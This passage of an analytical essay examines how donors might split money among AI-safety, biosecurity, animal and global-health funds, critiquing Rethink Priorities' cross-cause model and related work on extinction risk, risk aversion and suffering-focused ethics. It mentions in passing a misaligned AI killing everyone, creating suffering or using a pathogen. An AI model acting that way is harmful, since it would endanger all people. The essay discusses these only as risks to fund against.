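This can turn a narrow win into a tie. Under MEC, the funder's options score 5.85 for P, 5.5 for A, 4.3 for W and 3.65 for S. Suppose she divides her budget into ten equal parts, and each part an option receives cuts its score for the next part by 10%. P gets the first part and its score drops to about 5.27, so A gets the second. After all ten, P and A have four parts each, W has two and S has none.

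In the walkthrough's example of a human-focused longtermist with $100 million, the biosecurity fund gets $60 million and the nuclear fund $40 million. The AI fund gets nothing, because its first dollar scores less than the last dollar given to either of the other funds.

### Where the money went

At launch, the model combined 14 worldviews and assumed a budget of $200 million. Five of the 14, with 30% of the total credence, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Consequentialist theories had about 60% of the credence.

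Comments on Rethink Priorities' announcement roughly indicate the resulting split. Chris Leong questioned giving 46% to animal welfare, and Nick Laing noted that one animal fund received 13% of the total. Another reader objected that animals got 2.5 times as much as human welfare, and that "AI risk" got about a third of the total, twice as much as public health. If animals got 46%, human welfare got about 18%, which leaves about 36%. That is twice 18%, so the reader's figure for AI risk was almost certainly the combined share of all three catastrophic-risk funds. The AI fund would then have received only part of that 36%, with the rest going to biosecurity and nuclear policy.

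Animal welfare's share was still relatively large in November 2026. Rethink Priorities gives three main reasons: animals greatly outnumber humans, some projects help them very cheaply, and the results are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. The share also depends on the animals' moral weights. Rethink Priorities says AI doesn't get all the money because many AI projects are highly speculative, people need help now, and even slight risk aversion favours a mixture. Risk aversion seems the most important of these reasons for this model, since risk neutrality can lead it to give all the money to catastrophic-risk funds.

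The first payout was a little over $700,000, less than one of the model's $2 million steps, but Rethink Priorities divided it according to the split for $200 million. With diminishing returns, the best use of the first $700,000 may be quite different from the best use of $200 million. Rethink Priorities argues that each donor is contributing to something like one very large donor, so the split should suit the total. This makes sense if the fund grows to that size, or if other donors' money has already gone to the best opportunities. Otherwise, a small donor who accepts the model's inputs might do more good by giving to whichever fund ranks first.

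A split designed for $200 million could also give some funds more than they can spend quickly. If the three catastrophic-risk funds shared 36% equally, each would get $24 million. The AI fund granted $11.1 million in its first nine months, to September 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. Rethink Priorities expects some recommended amounts to be several times a fund's current budget, so it may hold back part of the money until good opportunities appear.

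### How AI affects the value of other work

Advanced AI could make today's charity work less valuable. A campaign that would improve chicken farms in ten years achieves nothing if an AI catastrophe happens first, and it may achieve little if new technology replaces those farms. At launch, the model accounted for this by applying a single 40% discount to the score of every fund not working on AI risk.

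When Leong asked where the 40% came from, Davis said it was an approximation with no rigorous model behind it. He had informally asked several people who work on AI or on setting priorities, including some at AI labs, and combined their answers with his own judgement. He hoped to replace it with a formal survey or a structured expert panel. He also wanted to separate the chance that a project achieves nothing from a general fall in its effectiveness.

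Davis also reported that the exact figure made little difference. Raising the discount to 90% did not greatly change what went to animals, gave only slightly more to AI, and reduced the total for catastrophic risks, probably because it also applied to the biosecurity and nuclear funds. The walkthrough's scores suggest why AI gained so little, although they come from data about seven weeks older than the launch split. For the AI fund to overtake the biosecurity fund under the longtermist worldview, the discount d must satisfy

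(1 − d) × 1.12 × 10³¹ < 1.10 × 10³⁰

which means that d must be above about 90%. And if a worldview scores the AI fund below zero because it fears backfires, no discount short of 100% on the other funds can make AI its first choice. A fund that scores 10 still scores 1 after a 90% cut.

Davis's test is therefore good evidence that the 40% was not decisive, at least with the launch inputs. But it tested only a uniform discount, and AI might help some projects while making others pointless. Davis suggested that AI could make it much cheaper to monitor conditions on farms, and that charities could change their plans as the technology developed. Leong expected animal charities to find adapting harder than biosecurity experts would. Biosecurity also overlaps with AI safety, since an AI system might use a pathogen to cause a catastrophe, and stocks of protective equipment would help in that case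 too.

By November 2026, Rethink Priorities had replaced the uniform discount and changed several other parts of the model.

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on other work | One discount for all non-AI funds, set at 40% | A separate multiplier for each fund |
| Weight on later effects | One factor for each period | Separate wash-out and cluelessness factors for each period |
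| Aggregation methods | Up to nine | Six |
| Effect with a weight of 1 | A year of human life | A year of human life with a disability |

Giving each non-AI fund its own multiplier can change their order, which a uniform discount can't do. If two funds score 10 and 8, a 40% cut to both leaves them at 6 and 4.8. Multipliers of 0.6 and 0.9 give them 6 and 7.2, which puts the second fund ahead. A multiplier above 1 means AI is likely to make a fund's work more effective. The multipliers don't include the chance that extinction cuts a fund's benefits short, which the model now handles separately.

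The new factors for later effects distinguish two reasons for ignoring the distant future. One donor may expect her grant's effects to fade, or the future to be smaller than the model assumes. Rethink Priorities calls this wash-out. Another may have no idea whether the distant effects will be good or bad, which is cluelessness. Both might have chosen a factor of 0 in May. But if new evidence showed that the effects of AI policy last for centuries, the first donor would have reason to count them, while the second might still not know whether they were good. Duffy acknowledged that the old factors also poorly distinguished clueless donors from those who count only people alive now.

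### Who chooses the inputs?

Laing's main concern about the fund was the researchers' backgrounds. He had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to review their earlier work, and concluded that half the team had been strong advocates for animal welfare and none had a special interest in global health. He thought this mattered because the cross-cause model involves perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions, and good researchers can still reach opposite conclusions from different starting points.

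Davis replied that the people on Laing's list were not the main contributors, and that the project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, had begun in global health. Davis had chosen some of the inputs himself, including the aggregation methods. He had started a global health charity, managed grants for animals and supported AI projects. He said that critics from all three fields had accused the team of favouring the others, and asked Laing to identify specific inputs that looked biased. He also argued that many of the inputs would be hard to rig, because nobody can easily predict how changing them would affect the result.

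Laing took his list from a team page that the fund's own website linked to, and Rethink Priorities says that most of the project team comes from that group and one other, so his inference was reasonable, even if it missed the project's leader. Davis is right that objections to particular inputs would be more useful. Outsiders can find mistakes this way, as when Vasco Grilo's question about the hen estimate led Duffy to correct a misprinted figure. But few people have time to check everything, and an assumption can be hard to notice when everyone on a team holds it. Laing and Davis both wanted other groups to build rival models, which would probably be a better test than arguing about anyone's career.

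Rethink Priorities has also received grants from Longview Philanthropy and the organisations behind all three animal funds, and has done paid research for GiveWell. It discloses these connections and says it assesses the funds independently.

### How precise is the result?

Exact percentages for each fund can make a recommendation look more certain than it is. Rethink Priorities accepts this and says many nearby allocations are probably just as defensible. It publishes a single split because a range doesn't specify where each dollar should go. That is a good reason to choose one split, but the fund could also publish a range so that donors could see whether, for example, the AI share stays above 5% under most reasonable inputs or often falls to zero. At launch, Duffy promised that a detailed sensitivity analysis would follow soon, but the team was still preparing it in November.

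The model also represents some moral views poorly, and adding uncertainty to its inputs would not fix this. It gives every option a single number by adding up effects across people and animals, so many small harms can outweigh one large harm. Many deontologists reject this, though a consequentialist may accept it. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that its non-consequentialist worldviews are proxies for what those theories would recommend and do not reproduce the theories' reasoning. The model omits virtue ethics and the capabilities approach, which judges lives by what people are able to do and be.

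One reader, Benton, had much less than 60% credence in consequentialism and could not find his preferred theory, W. D. Ross's account of several basic duties that can conflict. Duffy hoped Benton could represent it in the advanced mode. Benton could enter weights that produced roughly the right recommendations in familiar cases. But Ross's account requires a person to judge which duty is stronger in each situation, so weights that work for malaria nets might give the wrong answer about AI.

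### One fund for all AI work

The model can't rank AI strategies against one another, because a single fund represents all of them. Longview Philanthropy says the Frontier AI Fund pays for research, engineering, field-building, communications and advocacy. In the model, these activities share one set of estimates and one multiplier. If the AI fund's share rises from 10% to 15%, a donor can't tell from this whether the extra money should go to technical research or a campaign for new laws.

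When it launched the fund, Rethink Priorities criticised other funders for letting their general view of a cause decide how much each project gets, even though projects within a cause differ greatly in cost-effectiveness and risk. The same criticism applies to its own treatment of AI. Suppose an AI fund spends half its money on research that scores 10 and half on advocacy that scores −4 because it might backfire. The fund would average 3 and lose to a global health fund that scores 5, although the research is the best use of the money. Rethink Priorities relies on each fund's managers to choose good grants. That is sensible for a donor who trusts them, but it leaves the choice between strategies outside the model.

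AI grants can also affect one another, and the model doesn't represent these effects. For example, a clumsy pause campaign could make politicians less willing to listen to other AI safety proposals, or an extreme demand could make a moderate one look more acceptable. Rethink Priorities notes that when several groups are trying to influence policy in the same country, one group's mistake can damage the others' prospects, and that this problem may be greatest in AI.

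The team plans to assess more funders of AI work, including the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This would let the model compare grantmakers, but it could compare strategies only if each grantmaker specialised in one. The model currently has no separate fund for S. It has no fund for W either, but digital minds and AI welfare are on a longer-term list of possible additions.

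The multipliers for AI's effects on other causes don't help the invented funder much, because all four of her options are AI work. To use the model, she would have to replace the single AI fund with four entries. For A and P, she would need to estimate how much an extra $1 million changes the chance of extinction, how often it backfires, and how quickly returns diminish. For W and S, she would also need to add other kinds of benefit, because the model measures the results of catastrophic-risk work only in years of human life.

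## How much depends on the weight given to human survival?

To score a project that reduces extinction risk, a funder multiplies the reduction by the value of the future. That value depends on how long humanity lasts, how many people live in each period, how well they live, and how much danger comes later. Nobody can measure these, and reasonable guesses differ by many powers of ten.

In 2023, Rethink Priorities published CURVE, a series of studies that asked whether a funder who maximises expected value must put preventing extinction first. One of them, Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, gives a worked example. In it, the chance of extinction is 0.2229% a year for the next hundred years, or 20% over the century, and 0.01% a year after that. Each year that humanity survives is worth 1, and the world ends after 10,000 years in any case. The expected value of the future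 is then about 5,117 years. A project that halves the risk for the next five years makes humanity about 0.56% more likely to survive them, so it is worth 0.56% of 5,117, or about 28.6 years of a world like ours.

If the risk stayed at 0.2229% a year forever, the future would be worth only about 448 years, and the same project about 2.5.

### The time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, is the belief that risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows why the case for preventing extinction depends so heavily on this hypothesis.

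Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the chance of extinction in each century. If r never changes, the expected value of the future is

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

which is 4 centuries' worth when r is 20% and 999 when r is 0.1%. Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r, and surviving it is worth v ÷ r, counting this century and everything after it. The two r's cancel, so the project is worth f × v. Halving the risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the danger is greater there is more to prevent, but also less future to save.

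Even if each century's value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century, assuming the risk stays at 20% per century.

A time of perils changes the result, because a project that helps humanity through the dangerous period also gives it a better chance of the long, safe period afterwards. If the danger lasts N centuries and the risk then falls to q per century, the project is worth

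f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v × (1 − q) ÷ q

The part before the plus sign can never exceed v, so any astronomical value must come from the part after it. The table shows the value, in present centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if r is 20%.

| Later risk per century | 2 centuries of peril | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
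| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 for two centuries of peril and a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula gives 16.) The value is very large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first should put a lot of effort into staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does and might as well enjoy the time she has.

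Thorstad doubts that risk will fall far enough. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be more powerful. Some of them hope humanity will grow wiser or more united. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would give their governments at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. A stronger argument, from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that richer societies spend more on safety, which under some conditions drives risk towards zero. In his model, however, the danger comes from consumption, whereas engineered pandemics and dangerous AI come mainly from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids could be used to direct one at Earth.

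Thorstad leaves aside the argument that matters most to funders of AI work, which is that AI itself could end the time of perils. If people build a very capable system that does what they intend, it could help them control every other danger. This would make alignment research unusually valuable, because success would reduce later risks as well as the present one. David Bernard's CURVE study of this argument found 18 premises that it may need, according to the review *Rethink’s CURVE Sequence*. If the premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be 15%. At 70% each, it would be about 0.2%. These figures probably understate the chance, because the premises are surely not independent. A world that manages one part of the transition well is more likely to manage the rest.

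A funder who maximises expected value can't ignore even a small chance that the risk to human survival will fall sharply. Suppose she has 1% credence that the risk will fall from 20% to 0.1% per century after two centuries, and 99% credence that it will stay at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the risk later falls and 0.1 centuries if it doesn't. The expected value is about 0.26 centuries, and more than 60% of it comes from the 1% chance that the risk falls.

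### Twenty versions of the future

Muñoz Morán combined four possible paths for risk with five for the value of each year. The value paths range from constant value to growth with the cube of time, which is roughly what would happen if humanity spread through space in all directions. The project in the next table cuts the yearly risk by one part in 10,000 for five years. The table gives its value as an amount of time in a world like today's.

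| Path of risk | Constant value | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.4 hours | 4 months |
| Falls steadily | 4.6 hours | 7 months |
| Time of perils | 3.2 days | 54,600 years |
| Two dangerous periods | 2.7 days | 44,100 years |

The largest figure is about 110 million times the smallest, although the project does the same thing in every case. Fast growth and a time of perils produce a huge value only in combination. Adding a second dangerous period lowers the value by less than a fifth.

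How long the effect lasts also matters. Assuming a time of perils and cubic growth, a project that lowers risk for 50 years is worth ten times as much as one that lowers it for five, but extending the effect from 50 years to 500 multiplies the value by only 2.4. Muñoz Morán suspects that few projects reduce risk for more than 50 years. Governments repeal laws, technology changes, and someone else might have done the same thing a few years later.

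The value is finite in all 20 scenarios, so none can dominate the others by having infinite value. But a scenario with a minuscule credence can still overshadow others. A one-in-a-million chance of the 54,600-year scenario contributes about 100 times as much to the expected value as near-certainty in the 4.4-hour one. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a summary of the study, is therefore too reassuring when it concludes from the finite values that this can't happen.

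### Ignoring the most optimistic outcomes

The cross-cause model that Rethink Priorities launched in 2026 largely assumes a time of perils. In the comments on the launch, the organisation's Laura Duffy said it does so because the assumption makes the far future possible to model and because many people who work on catastrophic risks believe it. She also called the assumption a weakness, because risk might stay flat or keep returning.

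The table shows Rethink Priorities' published scores for its human-focused longtermist worldview, under the neutral risk profile and an upside-sceptical one that heavily discounts the best 2.5% of results.

| Fund | Neutral | Upside-sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

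Results up to the 97.5th percentile keep their full weight. Above that, a result at percentile p gets the weight

e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5))

which falls to 1% at the 99th percentile. The model sets it to zero from the 99.9th and then rescales all the weights by their average. The best 2.5% of results keep about 13% of their normal influence, nearly all of it close to the cut-off.

This can turn a good project into a bad one. Suppose a grant has a 2% chance of preventing a catastrophe, worth +1,000, and a 1% chance of causing one, worth −1,000. Otherwise it does nothing. Its plain average is +10. The sceptical profile discards almost all of the successes because they are among the best 2.5% of results, but it counts every failure in full, so the score falls to about −9.5. The score is negative even though the most likely outcome, by far, is no effect, so the profile doesn't have to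 treat the most likely outcome as slightly harmful, as Rethink Priorities describes it doing. GiveWell's score barely changes because its best results are not much better than its ordinary ones.

Rethink Priorities doesn't explain why the AI fund falls furthest, but its scores suggest a reason. The two profiles imply that the part of the AI fund's value that the discount removes is about +2.8 × 10³¹, and the rest is about −2.7 × 10³¹. For the biosecurity fund, these parts are about +1.2 × 10³¹ and −0.05 × 10³¹. The AI fund therefore has the larger upside, but its downside is about 50 times as large as the biosecurity fund's. Its neutral score is the small difference between its upside and downside, so that score would also be negative if the losses were just 5% larger.

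The most likely cause is that the researchers gave AI grants a greater chance of backfiring, or assumed more damage when they do. People disagree about such inputs. One reader of the introduction to CURVE argued that concern about AI safety had inspired the founding of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which then made AI more capable. Another replied that such companies would have appeared anyway. A funder who agrees with the second reader should probably assume a smaller downside for AI grants, and because of the cancellation, even a modest change could greatly alter the AI fund's score.

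### Combining the two attitudes to risk

Suppose a donor with $10 million puts 80% credence in the sceptical worldview and 20% in the neutral one. If the donor splits the money in proportion to these credences and gives each share to the option that scores highest under that worldview, GiveWell gets $8 million and the biosecurity fund gets $2 million. Under MEC, the biosecurity fund gets all $10 million, because its average score is 0.2 × 1.12 × 10³¹ − 0.8 × 5.18 × 10²⁹, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰, while GiveWell's is still about 20,000.

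Rethink Priorities concludes that the 80% credence makes no practical difference under MEC. This is true of the choice between biosecurity and GiveWell at these credences, but the sceptic can still change the results at other credences or for other funds, because she gives the catastrophic-risk funds enormous negative scores. The biosecurity fund's average falls below zero once the neutral worldview has less than about 4.4% credence, and GiveWell then ranks higher. The AI fund's average is negative unless the neutral worldview has more than about 96% credence, so on these inputs a donor who was 95% sure that she should be risk-neutral would still rate a grant to the AI fund as worse than one that achieved nothing.

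The AI fund gets nothing in any of the scenarios that Rethink Priorities describes. In one, with a $100 million budget and 70% credence in the neutral worldview, $40 million goes to biosecurity, $30 million to nuclear work and $30 million to GiveWell.

### Donors who can't foresee the far future

The worldviews behind the Cross-Cause Fund's split are more varied. Five of them, which Rethink Priorities calls clueless, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Together they had 30% of the credence at launch.

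Without them, the far future is almost impossible to outweigh. The biosecurity fund's neutral score comes almost entirely from the period after 500 years, to which the worldview in the table gives a weight of 0.1. Ignoring the lives the fund might save sooner, that weight would have to drop to about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ for the fund's score to fall to GiveWell's level. No donor could have a considered opinion about whether the right weight is above or below a number that small, so in practice she must decide whether to count the far future at all.

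The protection that the clueless worldviews give depends on the aggregation method. With proportional budgets, they control 30% of the money. Under MEC, they only reduce a score of around 10³¹ by 30%. A cautious donor may also reject work on catastrophic risks, even if they count the far future. Duffy pointed out that a highly risk-averse person who gives the period after 500 years a weight of 1% might avoid any fund with a real chance of making extinction more likely, because the harm would be permanent.

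When readers asked why the model includes effects after 500 years but not the effects of animal campaigns on soil insects, Nick Laing said he would leave out both. Duffy replied that researchers already have methods for modelling extinction risk and broadly agree that extinction would be bad. This only partly answers a donor who agrees that extinction would be bad but has no idea whether a particular AI policy grant makes it more or less likely.

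Ignoring everything after 100 years is a crude way to express this doubt. Duffy suggested discounting estimates more heavily the further ahead they reach, as Bernard did in another CURVE study. Bernard used randomised trials in development economics to measure how uncertainty grows over 1 to 20 years, and found that longer-range estimates deserve progressively less weight. Extrapolating from 20-year trials to 500-year forecasts is a big step, but a gradual discount would at least avoid treating year 99 and year 101 as completely different.

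Funding global health doesn't avoid this problem either. Saving a person's life affects how many animals people farm and eat, and for this reason one commenter on CURVE's introduction doubted that global health work does good overall. Another replied that such doubt is a matter of degree and applies to every cause, so the reasonable response is to estimate what one can and act on the estimate.

### Counting only the next few generations

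Some advocates say that preventing extinction is worth the money even if we count only people alive now, their children and their grandchildren. In a CURVE study for Rethink Priorities, Duffy tested this by counting only human lives over the next 120 to 180 years. She imagined 12 projects costing $100 million each. They differed in how likely they were to have any effect, how likely that effect was to be good, and how much they would lower the risk if they succeeded.

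The results depended mainly on how many basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of risk a project could remove per billion dollars. A project that removed about 1.5 basis points on average did ten times as much good per dollar as malaria nets. Projects that removed less than 1 were roughly comparable with nets. To do ten times as much good per dollar as campaigns for caged hens, using Rethink Priorities' own moral weights for hens, a project had to remove roughly 100, which Duffy considered implausible.

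The next table compares two of Duffy's projects with nets and hen campaigns. The reliable project has a 90% chance of affecting the risk, and if it does, a 90% chance of lowering it. The long shot has a 20% chance of having any effect, and if it does, a 45% chance of doing harm, but success would lower the risk far more. The scores are in healthy years of life per $1,000. In the right-hand column, she adjusted them for a slight aversion to making no difference or doing harm.

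| | Risk-neutral | Slightly risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 806 | about −500 |
| Reliable project | 188 | about 32 |
| Hen campaigns, low moral weights | 73 | about 50 |
| Malaria nets | 19 | about 16 |

The long shot falls from best to worst. The reliable project stays ahead of nets here, but under another formula for the same attitude it drops to about 2, well below them. So concern for the next few generations can justify some spending on extinction risk without any assumption about the far future, provided the project is unlikely to backfire, but it doesn't justify ranking that spending far above everything else.

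Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, by Duffy, extends the comparison to longer periods. If preventing a catastrophe secures 10,000 to 100,000 years of human life, a risk-neutral donor should rate existential-risk projects between 5 and 100 times as highly as the best animal work. If it secures only 100 to 1,000 years, the two are comparable. Given a choice between saving 10 people for certain and gambling on saving 1,000, a risk-neutral person gambles if the chance of success is above 1%. But according to one of Duffy's models, anyone who would insist on at least a 3% chance should fund none of the existential-risk projects she tested, whichever period applies.

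Risk aversion can also favour preventing extinction, depending on what people most want to avoid. Those who want to avoid the worst states of the world, and who count extinction among them, should give this work extra weight, while those more concerned about wasting their money or causing harm should give it less.

A donor probably shouldn't care so much about making a difference herself. If each of a hundred donors turns down a separate 1% chance of saving 1,200 people in order to save 10 for certain, together they save 1,000 people instead of an average of 1,200. But this argument is weaker for extinction. Humanity either survives or it doesn't, so a hundred funders of AI safety can't rely on their successes and failures averaging out.

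### Better futures

All these calculations are about how to make sure there is a future, and they take its quality as given. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even someone who is confident that survival is good needs to know how good it is before deciding how much to spend on it. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill argues that improving the future we get if we survive may matter more than raising the chance of surviving.

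MacAskill's model multiplies the chance of survival by the average value of a surviving future, measured as a share of the value of the best feasible future. If the chance of survival is 80% and the average value is 10%, the expected value is 8% of the best possible. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. He concludes that the shortfall in quality is 36 times as large a problem as the risk of not surviving.

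The ratio of 36 is calculated correctly, but it compares complete solutions to the two problems, which no funder can buy. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to the total, while raising the average quality by one percentage point adds 0.8, or 8 times as much. A funder should still prefer survival if her money would raise its chance by more than 8 times as many percentage points as it would raise quality.

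The low figure for quality is based on the idea that only a narrow range of futures would be very good. A rich, free and peaceful civilisation could still lose most of its potential value through one lasting moral mistake, such as mistreating a vast number of digital minds. If five such mistakes each halved the future's value, a civilisation that made all of them would be left with about 3% of it.

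Someone with more ordinary standards might say that a rich, free and peaceful world has most of the value of the best possible one. If she puts the average quality of the future, given survival, at 80%, the same as the chance of survival, then the risk of extinction and the shortfall in quality are equally large problems. The case for improving quality is therefore strongest for people who think value keeps growing in proportion to resources, because on their view a pleasant civilisation that is small or wasteful falls far short of the best.

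Another reply is that people who survive will have time to reflect and correct their mistakes, so survival is the more urgent task. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people would converge on the right values, though they think trade between groups with different values could help. They also expect advanced AI to make some early choices permanent, for example by letting whoever controls it entrench their institutions. If they are right, waiting to correct mistakes would be dangerous.

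Permanence also helps with the problem of fading effects. Humanity can survive one dangerous century and die out in the next, whereas good institutions or values might last once in place. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence* suggests that efforts to steer towards a better permanent state could therefore escape many criticisms of work to prevent extinction. Its examples are influencing who develops general AI first and how well artificial minds live. But it also notes that a better permanent state achieves little if humanity soon goes extinct.

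The most practical objection is that nobody yet has a good way to measure progress. A funder can at least ask whether a research team has made AI systems easier to control, but it is much harder to tell whether a grant has improved the values of a civilisation that doesn't exist yet. This difficulty is a reason to expect less from each dollar. However, it may also explain why few people work on the problem, and the first projects in a neglected field are often the most valuable.

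### Break-even weights in the example

In the invented example, the total longtermist's scores depend on all these assumptions. Multiplying her row by 1.3 was just enough to put alignment research (A) ahead of the pause campaign (P) under MEC. If her row is multiplied by m, A scores 4m + 1.5 and P scores 2.8m + 3.05, so A overtakes P once m is above about 1.29. Raising the credence in her view from 40% to just over 46%, and shrinking the others in proportion, has the same effect.

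| Multiplier on the longtermist's scores | Winner under MEC |
|---|---|
| Below 0.19 | Work against worst-case suffering (S) |
| 0.19 to 0.22 | Digital-minds welfare work (W) |
| 0.23 to 1.29 | Pause campaign (P) |
| Above 1.29 | Alignment research (A) |

Assuming a time of perils instead of constant risk made Muñoz Morán's five-year project more than 11 times as valuable. If the funder set the longtermist's stakes assuming constant risk and then switched to a time of perils, A would win easily. The opposite switch would divide the row by 11 and leave S in first place.

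Becoming clueless about the far future also affects the suffering-focused row, which depends heavily on distant outcomes too. If the funder sets both rows to zero, W wins with 2.0 points, followed by P with 1.8, A with 1.5 and S with 1.15.

MacAskill's argument would change the scores in the longtermist's row. Suppose it convinces her that the treatment of digital minds will greatly affect how good the future is, and she raises her score for W from 2 to 6. She still prefers both A and P, but W's expected score rises from 4.3 to 5.9, just above P's 5.85.

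## What changes when suffering counts for more?

A funder who thinks her model gives suffering too little weight can correct it in three ways. She can count a unit of suffering as worse than a unit of happiness is good. She can treat the two as equal but count more kinds of sufferer, such as chickens, shrimp or digital minds. Or she can keep her values and give the worst outcomes more weight than their probability alone justifies. All three raise the score of work to reduce suffering, but they affect work on human survival differently. She may still put survival first after adding shrimp to her model, but if she thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture, she may doubt that survival is worth the risk of more torture.

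### Why suffering might outweigh happiness

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing vast future suffering, relies mainly on thought experiments in *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016). In one, you can fly to an empty planet and create a million happy beings, or to an inhabited planet and make 1,000 miserable beings happy. Many people would choose the inhabited planet, perhaps only because they care more about beings who already exist than about those who might. But most people also think it matters a great deal to avoid creating miserable beings, who don't exist yet either. The Center concludes that creating happiness is less urgent than preventing misery.

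In another thought experiment, you choose between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a virtual world. Anyone who chooses death must think that the week of torture outweighs more than 2,000 weeks of bliss. Some people would accept the torture, but the Center doubts that this entitles them to make the same trade for others. For example, you might walk across hot sand to swim in the sea, but it is less clear that you should program a computer to create some painful moments of walking on sand and many more happy moments of swimming if no one who feels the pain gets to swim.

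The Center also imagines 1,000 monks meditating in perfect contentment, ten minutes before their temple collapses and kills them. Releasing a gas that made them euphoric would be nice but hardly urgent, whereas turning the mild suffering of 1,000 people into agony would be terrible. This is good evidence that many people value the two changes differently, but weaker evidence about what an ideal future would be worth. Human pains may be more intense than human pleasures because one injury can end an animal's chance of reproducing, while one good meal can't secure it. Minds designed differently might not have this imbalance.

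In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) imagines that we are walking past a house where someone is being tormented and that we could safely help. He asks what could matter more than helping, and why it should matter who the sufferer is or how far away they are. The case makes extreme suffering a strong priority, but someone who would stop to help could still think that a long, happy future for billions of people matters more.

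The arguments from torture support a very large weight for extreme suffering, but not for mild suffering such as headaches. Suppose a donor gives torture-level suffering a weight of 2,000 and everything else a weight of 1. A future in which one life in 10,000 is spent in such suffering, and the rest are happy, is still good by her standards, because 9,999 is more than 2,000. If the proportion is one in 1,000, the future is worse than nothing. She therefore needs a forecast of extreme suffering specifically, not just of suffering in general.

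### When survival stops looking good

Suppose that humanity, if it survives, has a chance p of a future with G units of happiness and a chance 1 − p of one with B units of suffering. Extinction counts as zero. If each unit of suffering has a weight w, survival is worth

p × G − w × (1 − p) × B

This falls to zero at the break-even weight

w = pG ÷ ((1 − p)B)

Above that weight, survival is bad on average. The table shows the break-even weight for several values of p.

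| Chance of the good future | B equal to G | B ten times G |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 99 | 9.9 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 99.9 |

If the chance of a good future is 90% and the bad future would be as bad as the good one is good, someone who counts suffering five times as heavily as happiness should still want humanity to survive. If the bad future would be ten times as bad, the break-even weight is 0.9, so even someone who counts the two equally should expect survival to do more harm than good. People who seem to disagree about values when they disagree about survival may therefore be disagreeing about facts. When the good and bad futures are equally extreme, someone who gives suffering a weight of 50 but is 99% sure of a good future will support survival, while someone who gives it a weight of 2 but sees a 50% chance of a good future will not.

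The same formula works for a single future that contains both happiness and misery. In the earlier example, with 99 billion happy people and 1 billion miserable ones, the break-even weight is 99. On the view that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, no finite G is large enough, and any real chance of such suffering makes survival bad.

The break-even weight can also depend on the size of the future. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that values other than preventing suffering have diminishing returns. If the billionth happy life adds less than the first, but the billionth miserable life is as bad as the first, B grows faster than G as the population rises. A larger future would then have a lower break-even weight, whereas longtermists usually argue that survival matters more because the future could be so large.

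### Preventing extinction or improving the future

A grant that only prevents extinction makes it more likely that humanity gets whatever future it would have had, good or bad. A grant that improves the future moves probability from the bad outcome to the good one. Each percentage point moved is worth 0.01 × (G + wB), because it adds happiness and removes suffering. The next table compares the two kinds of grant when p is 90% and both G and B are 100. For the grant that improves the future, it assumes that the world survives.

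| Weight on suffering | One point less risk of extinction | One point moved from bad to good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −1.1 | 21 |

The value of improving the future rises with the weight on suffering and never becomes negative. Preventing extinction can still be the better use of money, because a point of improvement might cost far more than a point of survival. At a weight of 1, a funder should prefer preventing extinction if a point of improvement costs more than two and a half times as much as a point of survival. At a weight of 5, it would have to cost more than 15 times as much.

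The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* warns that AI could increase suffering by enabling misuse, intensifying conflict, strengthening harmful institutions or concentrating power. A funder could improve the future by working to prevent any of these, without trying to change the chance of extinction. The best choice also depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive. Dickens (2026), in *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures*, lists moral philosophy, traditional animal advocacy and efforts to widen the range of beings people care about among the slow work that makes sense if superintelligence is far off.

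Alignment research doesn't fit neatly into either column, because a misaligned AI that killed everyone might go on to create suffering of its own. Extinction through AI would then be worse than zero. If it led on average to M units of suffering, replacing it with human survival would be worth

p × G − w × ((1 − p) × B − M)

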